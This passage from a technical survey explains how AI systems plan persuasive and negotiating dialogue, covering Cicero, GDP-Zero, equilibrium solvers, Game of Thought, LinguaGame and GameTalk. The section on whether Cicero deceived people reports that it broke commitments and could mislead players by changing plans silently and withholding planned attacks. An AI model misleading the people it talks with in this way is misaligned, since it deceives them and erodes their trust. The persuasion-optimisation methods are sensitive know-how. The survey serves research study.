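Cicero then chooses its own orders as a best reply to these predictions. It applies a much weaker penalty to itself (λ = 0.003), so it can depart from what a typical person would do when the typical move is a mistake. In the example with England, if England's reply is friendly, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw, so it pulls back its own fleet. If the reply is hostile, it predicts about a 90% chance that England will attack, so it sends the fleet to attack Edinburgh and leaves its armies on the coast to defend. If England agrees on condition that France also abandon two coastal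 territories, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies in those territories.

### From the plan to the message

The planner passes its decision to a language model with 2.7 billion parameters as an "intent", a list of orders for Cicero and for the player it is addressing. Cicero's orders in the list are those it currently plans to give this turn. For the other player, the planner picks the orders that are best for Cicero among those the player might plausibly give. If the intent has Cicero entering Bulgaria with Italy's support, the language model may write a message asking Italy for that support.

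To learn this, the language model needed examples of messages paired with intents, but the human records contained only messages and final orders. The final orders were a poor substitute for intents because players sometimes lied or changed their minds. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another model on conversations that appeared truthful and used it to infer which orders each message suggested. On a small test, the inferred orders matched the message 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

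Experts then rated messages written for 126 game situations:

| Information given to the language model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Notably good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, board and intents | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Knowing the board did most to prevent impossible statements, while the intents did more to keep the messages in line with the plan.

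Cicero still generates some bad messages, so it filters messages before sending them. A group of 16 classifiers looks for nonsense and caught 83% of it in a test. Another filter removes messages that make the intended orders seem less likely. A third reruns the planner as if Cicero had sent the message and rejects the message if it would worsen Cicero's prospects, for example by revealing an attack to the victim. In 62% of cases, experts preferred a message that passed this filter to one it rejected, which is only slightly better than chance.

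Cicero recalculates its intents whenever it sends or receives a message, and it plays the latest plan at the end of the turn.

### The league trial

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who did not know that one player in their game was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. An even split among seven players would give each 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

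During the games, no player wrote anything to suggest they thought they were talking to an AI. The league allowed only five minutes for each round of negotiation, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that this time pressure helped Cicero's mistakes go unnoticed.

The gain therefore carried over to players that Cicero had never met. Cicero learned its model of other players from thousands of real games, whereas the 2017 bot learned against a single opponent. But Cicero was built for one game, and the league results do not separate the effect of its messages from that of its orders.

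### How much the messages helped

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate them. They ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. In some games the three wrote normally, in others they could exchange only statements about game actions, and in the rest they sent random messages from old games. They did best with statements about actions, which gained them an estimated 0.2 supply centres over random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), compared with a gain of 2.8 from playing France instead of Russia.

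This suggests that Cicero wins mainly through its tactics. However, copies of the same planner can probably predict each other fairly well without talking, so messages may matter more in games with people.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also arranged 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the other seats. Copies of Cicero won 20 games, but they held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 if every seat had had an equal chance.

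To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned orders before the conversations began, and took Cicero's plans from its records. They counted an attempt as successful if the listener adopted a suggested order that was not in their original plan.

| Speaker and listener | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% |
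| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% |

So people were about twice as good as Cicero at changing another person's mind. Distrust may explain part of the gap, because these people, unlike the league players, knew that a program was taking part and could usually identify it by the end of a game.

### Whether Cicero deceived people

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as largely honest because the planner gives the language model the orders Cicero intends to play. Wongkamjan and colleagues found broken commitments in 0.76% of its messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the broken commitments flagged by their automatic detector were real, so the size of this difference is uncertain. People still suspected Cicero more often, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people.

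Cicero can mislead people without planning to lie. It can make a promise to one player, change its plan after talking to another, and never tell the first. The filter that protects its plans also keeps it from disclosing attacks. Its planner covers only the current turn, and an imitation model supplies the intents for later turns. A promise about next year's moves is therefore based on what a person might do in that position rather than on a plan.

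The people playing against Cicero were less honest. They marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero as deliberate lies (273 of roughly 5,150), compared with about 2% of their messages to each other (45 of roughly 2,280).

### GDP-Zero: searching through a conversation

Cicero's planner estimates how each message will affect this turn's orders, but not where the conversation might go next. It cannot plan to ask a question now for an answer that would help later, and it does not account for how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. GDP-Zero, which Yu, Chen and Yu (2023) presented in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, plans several turns of conversation ahead.

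The task is to persuade someone to donate to the charity Save the Children. At each turn the program chooses among seven dialogue acts:

- appealing to logic
- appealing to emotion
- appealing to the charity's credibility
- asking what the listener knows or thinks about the charity
- proposing a donation
- greeting
- replying without any persuasive strategy

GDP-Zero uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that helped programs master Go. The 2017 rollouts gave every candidate message the same number of simulated continuations. Tree search adds continuations one at a time and runs more of them for moves that have done well so far. GDP-Zero needs no training. It prompts one language model, the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, to propose acts, write the persuader's messages, play the listener and estimate the listener's willingness to donate.

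### One simulation with numbers

Suppose the listener has said, "I worry that my money would go on salaries." In this simplified example, the program has only three acts to choose from. It asks the language model 15 times what to do next. The model suggests the emotional appeal eight times, the credibility appeal five times and proposing a donation twice. The program adds one to each count so that no act is ruled out, then divides by the total of 18. The resulting proposal probabilities P are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, respectively.

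Every act starts with an assumed value Q of 0.25, the setting that Yu and colleagues used with people. Suppose the first simulation tried the emotional appeal and scored 0.20. To choose the next act to simulate, the program calculates

Q + P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this act).

The second term is a bonus for acts that the model rates as probable but the search has rarely tried. The formula printed in the paper leaves out P, but without it the model's proposals would not affect the search.

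| Act | P | Visits | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional appeal | 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45 |
| Credibility appeal | 0.33 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.33 = 0.58 |
| Propose a donation | 0.17 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.17 = 0.42 |

The credibility appeal has the highest score. The language model writes a message about the charity's record and then, playing the listener, a reply to it. The program adds a question about donating and samples the listener's answer ten times. A donation counts as 1, a positive reaction as 0.5, a neutral one as 0, a negative one as −0.5 and a refusal as −1. If the answers are two donations, five positive reactions, two neutral ones and one negative one, the average is

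(2 × 1 + 5 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 − 1 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.40.

The credibility appeal now has one visit and a value of 0.40. Its selection score is still the highest, at 0.64 against 0.55 for the emotional appeal, so the third simulation follows it again and adds another act, such as proposing a donation. If that continuation scores −0.10, the credibility appeal's average value drops to 0.15 and the search tries the emotional appeal next.

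After ten simulations, the program picks the act with the most visits and sends the message that did best in simulation for that act. It stores up to three versions of the conversation for each sequence of acts, because with only one, an unlikely reply from the simulated listener could distort the value of everything that follows.

### What people thought of it

Yu and colleagues recruited people on Mechanical Turk to talk with GDP-Zero, ChatGPT without the search, or RAP, a system that followed planning rules based on expert knowledge. ChatGPT also picked an act before writing each message, so comparing it with GDP-Zero tests the value of looking ahead, not of separating strategy from wording. The ratings below are out of 5, except for the probability of donating.

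| | GDP-Zero | ChatGPT without search | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of donating (0 to 1) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Increased my intention to donate | 4.30 | 3.77 | 4.08 |
| Convincing | 4.38 | 4.10 | 4.11 |
| Manipulative | 2.29 | 2.96 | 2.64 |
| Natural | 4.38 | 4.03 | 4.25 |

GDP-Zero was rated more convincing and less manipulative than ChatGPT. It proposed a donation less often than ChatGPT in the first five turns and more often afterwards, which may explain both ratings. The difference in the probability of donating was not statistically significant.

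Each group had only 35 to 40 people. Of the 216 people who took part, 74 never reached or finished the survey, and Yu and colleagues excluded another 31 for failing basic checks. GDP-Zero took about 35 seconds to plan each message. If the waiting drove away people who were already losing interest, the ratings from those who stayed would be too favourable.

More searching improved GDP-Zero's messages but took much longer. When ChatGPT judged them, they beat ordinary ChatGPT's messages 53% of the time with 20 simulations and 59% with 50, but at 50 simulations each message took 740 seconds. Given two identical messages, ChatGPT chose the one listed first 95% of the time, so Yu and colleagues randomised the order.

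### Making the search faster

A system can save time by searching only when the decision is difficult. *Planning Like Human* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024) trains a small model to choose a dialogue act directly. If the most likely act is clearly more probable than the second, the system takes it at once; otherwise it runs a tree search. The small model also learns from the search's choices during training.

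*Broaden Your Scope!* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) removes the slowest part of tree search, writing out imaginary conversations. Its system, SCOPE, uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The numbers place a conversation at a point in a space of meanings, and each new message moves that point. SCOPE learns from past conversations where the point tends to move next and how much reward each location brings. During a live conversation, a language model proposes several complete replies, and the tree search follows their likely consequences from point to point without generating any more text.

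SCOPE earned more reward with one second of planning than ordinary tree search did with 70 seconds. Looking further ahead helped up to about four turns, after which the benefit levelled off.

However, neither test was a negotiation. A language model played the user, and it had no opposing interests or private facts worth hiding. One test rewarded longer replies from the user as a sign of engagement, although people also write more when they are confused or annoyed. The other rewarded the absence of harmful content. The speed-up should carry over to bargaining, but the tests didn't measure whether a point in the space of meanings keeps enough detail about who offered what.

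### The simulated listener

All these searches look for the message that works best on a simulated person, so the accuracy of the simulation limits the quality of the plan. Suppose that a credibility appeal is really worth 0.3 and an emotional appeal 0.1, but the simulated listener is so easily moved that the emotional appeal looks worth 0.5. With ten simulations, the program might still choose the credibility appeal by luck, but with a thousand it will almost certainly choose the emotional one, because extra simulations reduce random error without correcting the listener's bias. Because the search picks the highest estimate, it also tends to favour the acts that the simulation overrates the most.

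GDP-Zero is especially exposed to its language model's biases because the same model writes the appeal, simulates the reply and judges how well the appeal worked. If the model overestimates how persuasive a certain kind of argument is, nothing in the search will correct the error. Models trained to be agreeable may also give in more easily than people do. The 2017 rollouts, which used a much weaker model, also overestimated how readily people would yield.

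Cicero based its predictions on a large record of human play. Few kinds of conversation have such a record, so researchers still often rely on simulated people. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) used a simulated person for both training and final tests in charity persuasion and price bargaining. It set a stricter standard for success in the charity task, though, counting a promise to donate only if it still stood at the end of the conversation.

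### A separate model for strategy

Another way to avoid a slow search is to train a second language model to give advice. In EPO, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), a strategist reads the conversation and the speaker's goal and writes a suggestion in ordinary language, so unlike GDP-Zero it is not limited to a fixed list of acts. The speaker, which can be any language model, then writes the message and may ignore the advice. Only the strategist is trained, so the speaker keeps its general abilities.

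The strategist was Llama 3 8B, a small open model. It was trained by reinforcement learning on conversations in which both speakers had a strategist. After each conversation, GPT-4o marked which suggestions had been critical to reaching the goal. Those suggestions received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0.

Liu and colleagues tested it on SOTOPIA, a collection of role-played social situations in which each speaker has a private goal. None of the test situations appeared in training. Two copies of GPT-4o talked to each other, both with the same kind of strategist, and GPT-4o also scored how well they achieved their goals, from 0 to 10. On the harder situations, the averages were:

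| Strategist | Goal score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.27 |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 6.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained to imitate examples | 6.76 |
| Llama 3 8B, reinforcement learning | 7.20 |
| Llama 3 8B, reinforcement learning with repeated self-play | 7.78 |

Having a separate strategist helped a little, and training it helped much more. The strategist might only have learned to give advice that GPT-4o rates highly, since GPT-4o both rewarded the advice and scored the tests. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, because the score without repeated self-play was slightly higher, at 7.36, when Qwen2.5-72B rewarded the advice instead.

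Liu and colleagues also compared EPO with a single Llama model trained by reinforcement learning to both plan and speak. The single model scored 6.81, less than the 7.20 for EPO's separate strategist, which they take as support for separating planning from speaking. But the single model wrote its own dialogue, whereas GPT-4o wrote the dialogue for EPO's strategist, so the better speaker could account for the difference.

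When only one side had the trained strategist, that side achieved less of its goal than a counterpart with an untrained strategist or none. The effect was clearest in competitive situations such as negotiations. Liu and colleagues suggest that the counterpart can detect the advice in the conversation and exploit it. Similarly, Cosentino and colleagues found that a car seller who knew the buyer's priorities ended up accommodating them. The main tests gave both sides the strategist, so they measure how well two advised speakers do together. They do not show whether the strategist would help one party get a better deal from a stranger.

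Liu and colleagues trained another strategist for online shopping and simulated household tasks. On types of household task it had not seen in training, it raised GPT-4o's average reward from 38.1 to 46.6. The method therefore works outside conversation, but the gain is not evidence that social skill transfers to such tasks, because this strategist was trained on shopping and household examples.

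### Keeping a goal while changing tactics

Recent reasoning models can do more of the planning themselves. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), from November, treats each message to the other person like a call to a software tool. The model reasons, acts, observes the reply and keeps its earlier reasoning for the next turn. For both models tested, this increased charity donations and buyers' margins in price negotiations. It also cut reasoning per decision by 42% to 82% compared with ordinary conversation with reasoning switched on.

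Remembering a plan is useful only if the model can also abandon the parts that fail. To test this, *Hierarchical Agenda Reasoning for Strategic Multi-Turn Dialogue Agents*, also from 2026, introduced StrategicBench, a set of 30 negotiation tasks inspired by teaching materials from Harvard's Program on Negotiation. Reasoning models did better than models trained only to follow instructions, but did not revise their strategy in response to what the opponent did.

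Hierarchical Agenda Reasoning keeps a lasting record of the speaker's goals, separate from the speaker's current tactics. A seller who wants a quick sale at a good price might first stress the condition of the car. If the buyer doesn't care about that, the seller can drop the argument and offer early delivery without giving up on the price. The method led to more agreements and better outcomes than instruction-tuned models and other prompting methods, and people rated the conversations more highly. After further training by reinforcement learning, the improvement extended to tasks and opponent personalities not included in training, though the tasks were still negotiations.

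## Using an equilibrium solver to choose what to say

GDP-Zero plans its messages around one simulated listener. An equilibrium solver instead works out strategies for both sides together, and each side's strategy must hold up against the other's best reply. Cicero did something similar for one turn of orders in Diplomacy. Gemp and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the approach to the conversation itself and released their code in OpenSpiel, a public library of games and solvers.

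### From emails to a game tree

Their moves are short instructions to a language model, which then writes the message. They used three kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | Instructions | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling a meeting | A day to propose, or a tone | The player's value for the agreed day, or zero |
| Trading fruit | A tone: calm, assertive, submissive or any | The change in value of the player's basket |
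| Debate | Appeal to logic, to the speaker's character or to emotion | A score from 0 to 1 |

In one fruit game, Bob starts with an apple and two bananas. He values an apple at 10, a banana at 5, a kiwi at 3 and a blueberry at 1, so swapping a banana for two kiwis gives him a payoff of 6 − 5 = 1. Before each email, the language model receives the conversation so far, Bob's basket and values, and an instruction such as "use a calm tone". The other player sees the email but not the instruction.

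A language model can write many different emails from the same instruction, and the solver has to account for this. The model's choice of words depends on random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed, so the same prompt and seed produce the same text. Gemp and colleagues therefore treat the choice of seed as a chance event in the game, with the seed drawn from a short list. Each branch of the game tree is then one specific conversation. When a conversation ends, a language model works out each player's payoff from the text.

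If every possible sentence had been a move, the solver would have had to find the best wording without using the language model's ability to write.

Even with a short list of instructions, the tree grows quickly. With four tones and two seeds, each message multiplies the number of branches by eight. A conversation of four messages has 8⁴ = 4,096 possible endings, and the language model must write 8 + 64 + 512 + 4,096 = 4,680 messages to fill in the tree. Two more messages raise the number of endings to 262,144. Writing each message and scoring each ending both require a call to a language model, which takes far more computation than updating the position after a move in chess. This limits the method to short exchanges with few instructions.

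### Counterfactual regret minimisation

The solver they used most is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. Poker programs that beat professionals use methods from this family. CFR goes through the whole tree many times. On each pass, it calculates how much better each move at every information state would have done than the player's current strategy, then shifts the strategy towards the moves that would have done better.

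Let v_t(I, a) be the value in round t of choosing move *a* at information state I. This is the player's expected payoff after that move, multiplied by the probability that chance and the other player bring the conversation to I. The player's own earlier choices are left out of that probability, as if the player had deliberately steered the conversation to I, which is why the value is "counterfactual". If σ_t(I, b) is the current probability of choosing move *b*, the running total of regret for move *a* is

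R_t(I, a) = R_{t−1}(I, a) + v_t(I, a) − Σ_b σ_t(I, b) · v_t(I, b).

In the next round, the player chooses each move with probability proportional to its total regret, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, all moves are equally likely.

In the meeting game, Paul has written "Could we do Tuesday?", and Ines can propose Tuesday, worth 4 to her, or Thursday, worth 9. She doesn't know whether Paul is flexible and would accept Thursday, or is tied to Tuesday and would refuse. In this example, a refusal ends the conversation with no meeting. In the first round, a flexible Paul reaches this point with probability 0.30 and a tied Paul with probability 0.20. Proposing Tuesday is then worth 0.50 × 4 = 2.00, and proposing Thursday is worth 0.30 × 9 = 2.70.

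| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of proposing Tuesday | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Value of proposing Thursday | 2.70 | 0.45 |
| Ines's probability of proposing Thursday | 50% | 100% |
| Value of her current strategy | 2.35 | 0.45 |
| Total regret for Tuesday | −0.35 | 0.20 |
| Total regret for Thursday | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Probability of Thursday in the next round | 100% | 64% |

After the first round, Ines always proposes Thursday. But CFR updates Paul's strategy too. A flexible Paul who asks for Tuesday now gets Thursday, which he dislikes. Suppose he therefore opens with a different message more often and reaches this point with probability 0.05. A Paul who asks for Tuesday is now probably tied to it, so proposing Thursday becomes a mistake. Ines's regret for Tuesday rises, and in the third round she proposes Thursday only 64% of the time.

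CFR returns the average strategy over all the rounds, which approaches an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game. Scheduling and trading are mixed games, where the guarantee is weaker. The players' joint behaviour approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would have done better on average by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. Such an equilibrium may depend on the players' choices being linked. In the tone game, two negotiators who take turns being firm average 2 points each. If each flips a separate coin instead, both are sometimes firm at once and the average drops to 1.5.

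### How much the solver's advice was worth

Gemp and colleagues had a language model generate games from a few examples, with new names, scenarios and private values. They ran the solver on 328 debates and on 67 scheduling games in which players chose a day to propose. They measured NashConv, the total that players could gain by each departing alone from the solver's strategies. They also measured how much one player gains by adopting the solver's strategy when everyone else follows the baseline. The baseline is a model given the instruction "any", which leaves the choice to the model.

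| | Remaining gain from deviating (NashConv) | Gain from adopting the solver's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (payoffs from 0 to 1) | 0.024 | 0.106 |
| Scheduling (payoffs from 0 to 20) | 0.417 | 1.596 |

Following the advice raised a player's payoff by about 11% of the whole payoff range in debate and 8% in scheduling. In both domains, this was roughly four times what the player could still gain by deviating from the advice. However, these gains are for a single advised player among unadvised ones. They could vanish if both players took the advice, as could the gain from being firm in the tone game.

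Both measurements also reuse the tree that the solver worked on, including its few seeds. If an instruction happened to produce an unusually persuasive email with one of those seeds, the solver would favour that instruction, and part of the measured gain would be due to luck.

### Whether the emails followed the instructions

An instruction only counts as a move if it changes the message. To test whether their instructions did, Gemp and colleagues showed debate messages to the model that had written them, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, and asked it whether each message appealed to logic, character or emotion. It was right for 75 of 100 messages, compared with 33 expected from guessing. It recognised 98% of the appeals to logic, but only 56% of those to character and 61% of those to emotion. The researchers got these results after adding definitions of the three styles to the prompt;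 without the definitions, the model was right for 59% of messages.

The instructions may have had an effect even if the figure is low, because a stern email and a frank one may read the same. But instructions that have little effect make NashConv look better than it should. If every instruction produced the same email, no player could gain by switching instructions, and NashConv would be zero even without any strategic skill. The gains over the baseline are therefore more informative than NashConv.

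Gemp and colleagues found that the scoring model made mistakes too, sometimes treating a final counter-proposal as a deal. If Bob's last email offered a banana for three kiwis and nobody accepted, his true payoff would be zero, but a faulty scorer would give him 9 − 5 = 4. A solver using such scores would learn to end on an ambitious offer.

### Inventing new instructions

CFR can only choose among the instructions that someone has listed. To extend the list, Gemp and colleagues adapted policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, developed for games with too many strategies to write down. PSRO starts with a few strategies for each player and repeats these steps:

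1. Play the strategies against each other and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Solve the table, for example for an equilibrium.
3. Find a new strategy that does well against the others' part of that solution, and add it to the table.

In the tone game, suppose yielding is the only tone at first. The table has one cell, where both players score 2. A firm tone earns 3 against yielding, so PSRO adds it. In the symmetric equilibrium of the larger table, each player is firm half the time and averages 1.5 points. PSRO would then look for a third tone that earns more than 1.5 against this mixture, and would stop if it found none.

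Lanctot and colleagues trained each new strategy by reinforcement learning, which is slow. Gemp and colleagues instead asked the language model for several new tones, tried each one against the current solution and kept the best. They also described more directed versions, such as showing the model the existing tones ranked by score and asking for better ones, but did not test them.

In fruit trading, the method started with the tones "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any", then added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic". "Submissive" had the highest probability at first but lost it to "assertive", "angry" and "enthusiastic" as the list grew. This is only one run, and the order in which tones appear depends on what the language model suggests.

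In the same run, the tone chosen depended on the kind of solution. Gemp and colleagues also computed the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains over having no deal. The result was calm, which suggests that both traders could do better by staying calm even though each has a reason to be more forceful. The tone game has the same tension. Its two one-sided outcomes each have a product of 3 × 1 = 3, while yielding/yielding has 2 × 2 = 4, so the bargaining solution favours the even split even though it is not an equilibrium.

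PSRO's guarantees hold only for two-player zero-sum games, as *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) points out. Lanctot and colleagues warn that in mixed games the new strategies can become too specialised for one equilibrium, and they reduce this risk by keeping every older strategy in play with at least a small probability. Even in a zero-sum game, the dialogue version may miss a better instruction, because it stops when the language model's suggestions bring no improvement.

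The computation needed to fill the table also rises steeply as players or strategies are added. With K strategies for each of n players, the table has Kⁿ entries, each averaged over many conversations.

### A network that imitates the solver

Solving a new tree before every conversation would be too slow for everyday use. Gemp and colleagues therefore solved 200 games in advance, with ten rounds of CFR each, and trained a small neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units to predict the solver's probabilities. For every information state, a language model wrote a summary, and another program turned it into a list of 768 numbers that the network took as input. In a new game, the network suggests an instruction at once, and the language model writes the email as before.

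Evaluating on held-out games tests transfer to new instances and guards against the luck of particular seeds. In these games, each player could send either a negotiator that followed the network or the baseline negotiator. At equilibrium, players chose the one that followed the network more often, so Gemp and colleagues conclude that imitating the solver improved the negotiator.

When an equilibrium mixes two options, though, both earn the same payoff against that mixture. The network's larger share of players' choices is therefore not a win rate, and it doesn't measure how much better the network's advice was.

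Gemp and colleagues caution that the strategies the network copied may not be equilibria, because these games are mixed. Mixed games can also have several incompatible equilibria, and a network that averages examples of "be firm" and "be yielding" may learn a strategy that fits none of them.

### What "less exploitable" means here

The low NashConv figures mean that a player has little to gain by switching to another instruction on the list. A real counterpart can do many other things, such as lie about their diary, set a deadline, stop replying or bring in a rival offer. Ines's false claim that Thursday was her only free day would not be a move in a game of tones, so the solver would not have prepared Paul for it, although the language model might write it by chance.

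The tests also had no human players, and the counterpart was always the same kind of language model. A strategy that suits one model's habits might do badly with another model, let alone with a person. In the 2017 experiments, the system that did best against a model did no better against people than the imitation model did. Gemp and colleagues suggest that submissive emails may have worked at first because language models respond to appeals to fairness, in which case the tactic might not work in negotiation generally.

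### Game of Thought: questions for the worst case

An equilibrium is most useful in a zero-sum game, where it guarantees a minimum payoff against any opponent. *Game of Thought* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) models a version of Twenty Questions as such a game. One player secretly picks an item from a known list, and the other asks yes-or-no questions until only one item fits the answers. The questioner loses one point per question, and the chooser tries to make that loss as large as possible.

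They give a small example with three items: Oppenheimer (a name that fits both the physicist and the film), Alan Turing, and the film *A Beautiful Mind*. The questioner has three questions:

- Is it related to codes? (no only for Oppenheimer)
- Is it a movie? (no only for Turing)
- Is it a person? (no only for *A Beautiful Mind*)

If the questioner always starts with the same question, the chooser can force a second one by avoiding the item that the first question singles out. If the questioner picks the first question at random, it has a one-in-three chance of identifying the item immediately, whichever item the chooser picked, so the expected number of questions is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3. A fixed plan cannot match this, so the best strategy has to be random.

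The penalty for each question can differ between items, as when a doctor needs to recognise a dangerous disease quickly. Suppose the penalty per question is 3 if the item is Oppenheimer and 2 otherwise. The questioner should then start with the codes question three quarters of the time and with each of the others an eighth of the time. The expected total penalty is then 3.75 for every item, so the chooser can't increase it by choosing a particular item.

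With longer lists, the full tree again takes too long to build. For 25 breeds of cat and dog, it had 3,763 information states and took five to six hours. Cui and colleagues therefore look only three questions ahead. At each point, a language model proposes three questions and sorts the remaining items by whether the answer to each question is yes or no. If *k* items would remain at the end of this lookahead, the program estimates that log₂ *k* more questions will be needed. This is optimistic because it assumes that each question splits the items in half.

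CFR then solves this small game, and the program draws the next question at random from the solution. After each answer, the program builds and solves a new game in which the chooser may pick again from the items still possible. The real chooser cannot do this, but this assumption keeps the program from relying on a guess about which items are likely, which an adversary could exploit.

Cui and colleagues compared Game of Thought with Uncertainty of Thought, a 2024 method that looks ahead in the same way but treats all items as equally likely and picks the most informative question. They also tested a model that simply asked its own questions. With GPT-4.1 doing the writing and sorting, the numbers of questions needed for the hardest item were:

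| Items | Game of Thought | Uncertainty of Thought | No lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 136 common items | 10.2 | 11 | 13.8 |
| 25 breeds | 7.4 | 9 | 7.8 |
| 100 diseases | 12.2 | 13 | 16.8 |
| 59 car faults | 7.9 | 9 | 12.7 |

The numbers for Game of Thought are averages over ten attempts at each item, so a single conversation can take longer. The improvement is about one question, and it grows when some items matter more than others. With diseases and faults weighted by severity, and random weights for the other lists, the worst-case weighted number of questions was 16% to 34% lower than with Uncertainty of Thought. For diseases occurring at realistic frequencies, both methods averaged about the same number of questions, so protecting against the worst case added little to the average.

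Game of Thought still asks more questions than necessary, partly because it looks only three questions ahead. On the 25 breeds, solving the full tree reduced the worst case from 7.4 to 5.64 questions. The method also depends on the language model proposing good questions. When one breed had a weight of 100 and the rest had a weight of 1, the best opening was to ask about that breed directly. Game of Thought did so whenever the language model proposed that question, and did much worse when the model didn't.

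The guarantee also depends on truthful and correct answers. In the tests, the answers came from the same sorting that the program had used for planning, so they could never contradict it. A patient may misunderstand a question, and one wrong answer would permanently rule out the correct disease. When Cui and colleagues tried to reproduce the older method with a separate model giving the answers, the answers often contradicted the sorting, which forced the program to start again.

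### LinguaGame: choosing words that make the purpose clear

In Twenty Questions, the players compete. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LinguaGame*, instead use an equilibrium for a cooperative purpose, even when the speakers are opponents in court. They reason that two opposing lawyers want different verdicts but still need to understand each other's arguments.

Before each message, the speaking model picks an intent and, where there are several ways to pursue it, a strategy. In court, for example, the intent might be to verify the other side's evidence and the strategy to challenge its legality. The model then writes three candidate messages. For each one, the listening model estimates the probabilities of the possible intents and strategies behind it. Both players receive the same payoff, which is the average of the probabilities the listener gives to the true intent and the true strategy.

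In one illustration, a defence lawyer wants to challenge the legality of some medical receipts. The lawyer can raise no objection, argue that the receipts are not legally valid, or suggest that they might be stolen. The speaking model initially gives these options probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. After the game, the probabilities are 10%, 70% and 20%, so the lawyer argues that the receipts are invalid, the option that states the lawyer's purpose most plainly.

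The solver is piKL, the algorithm that Cicero used, and it runs for 5,000 rounds without calling the language model again. Its penalty for straying from the original probabilities is essential, because without it the pair could settle on a private code in which "no objection" means "these receipts are illegal".

Ye and colleagues simulated 50 Chinese civil cases and 50 debates with Qwen2.5-32B, and had eight graduate students in law and linguistics judge the results. The game changed the choice of message 16.8% of the time. In a sample of 1,000 of these changes, the students preferred the new message 78.1% of the time, the original 9.5% of the time, and the third candidate the rest of the time. When DeepSeek-V3 simply picked the best of the same three candidates, its changes were improvements only 51.2% of the time.

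They also rated whole conversations out of 5. The middle column is for a system that picks an intent and a strategy but does not play the game.

| | Standard model | With intents and strategies | With the game as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.13 | 4.20 | 4.39 |
| Conciseness | 3.59 | 3.71 | 4.16 |
| Argument | 3.23 | 3.29 | 3.88 |
| Tactics | 3.34 | 3.39 | 4.01 |

Ye and colleagues attribute the last improvement to better wording, because both systems choose their intents and strategies in the same way. But the full system writes three candidates for each message, and some of the improvement may come from having several to choose from, whatever the method of choosing. They compared the game with other methods only on single messages, not on whole conversations. The conciseness rating is slightly odd, since conversations with the game were a little longer than those with intents and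 strategies alone.

The method is easy to adapt to different settings, as writing the list of intents and strategies for each one took about two hours. However, it does not train a model to win, and the students did not record whether the clearer lawyer got the better verdict. Being clear about one's purpose can be a disadvantage in bargaining. A seller whose every message reveals that they need a quick sale will be easy to understand but will probably get a lower price.

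## Training against a fixed opponent: GameTalk and price bargaining

A solver or a search must run before every message, whereas training is done in advance. Lewis and colleagues trained their 2017 network against a frozen opponent, and in 2026 several groups did the same with modern language models. A frozen opponent makes learning easier because a tactic that works early in training still works at the end, but the learner can also score well just by exploiting that opponent's habits.

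GameTalk (Conchello Vendrell et al., January 2026) pairs two copies of a small open model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and trains only one of them. At each turn, a player reasons in private, then either sends a message or makes its move in the game. Each player has at most five turns.

### Copying a conversation to credit a single turn

GameTalk uses branching to avoid crediting the poor turns in a winning conversation along with the good ones. The training program pauses a conversation at one of the learner's turns and makes eight copies. The learner writes a new reply in each copy, and each conversation then continues to the end. The copies are identical up to the pause, so any difference in their payoffs comes from the reply or from chance events after it. The program uses each copy's payoff to score only that reply.

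One way to turn the payoffs into credit is the calculation from the meeting example, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). A reply whose copy ends with payoff r_i gets the score

A_i = (r_i − mean of the payoffs) / standard deviation of the payoffs.

In GameTalk's version of rock-paper-scissors, a win earns 2, a draw 1 and a loss 0. Suppose four copies end in three wins and a loss. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, so each winning reply scores +0.58 and the losing one −1.73. If all four copies had won, every score would be zero, because there would be no difference in reward to separate good replies from bad.

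The program then adjusts the model to increase the average of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A) − β · KL.

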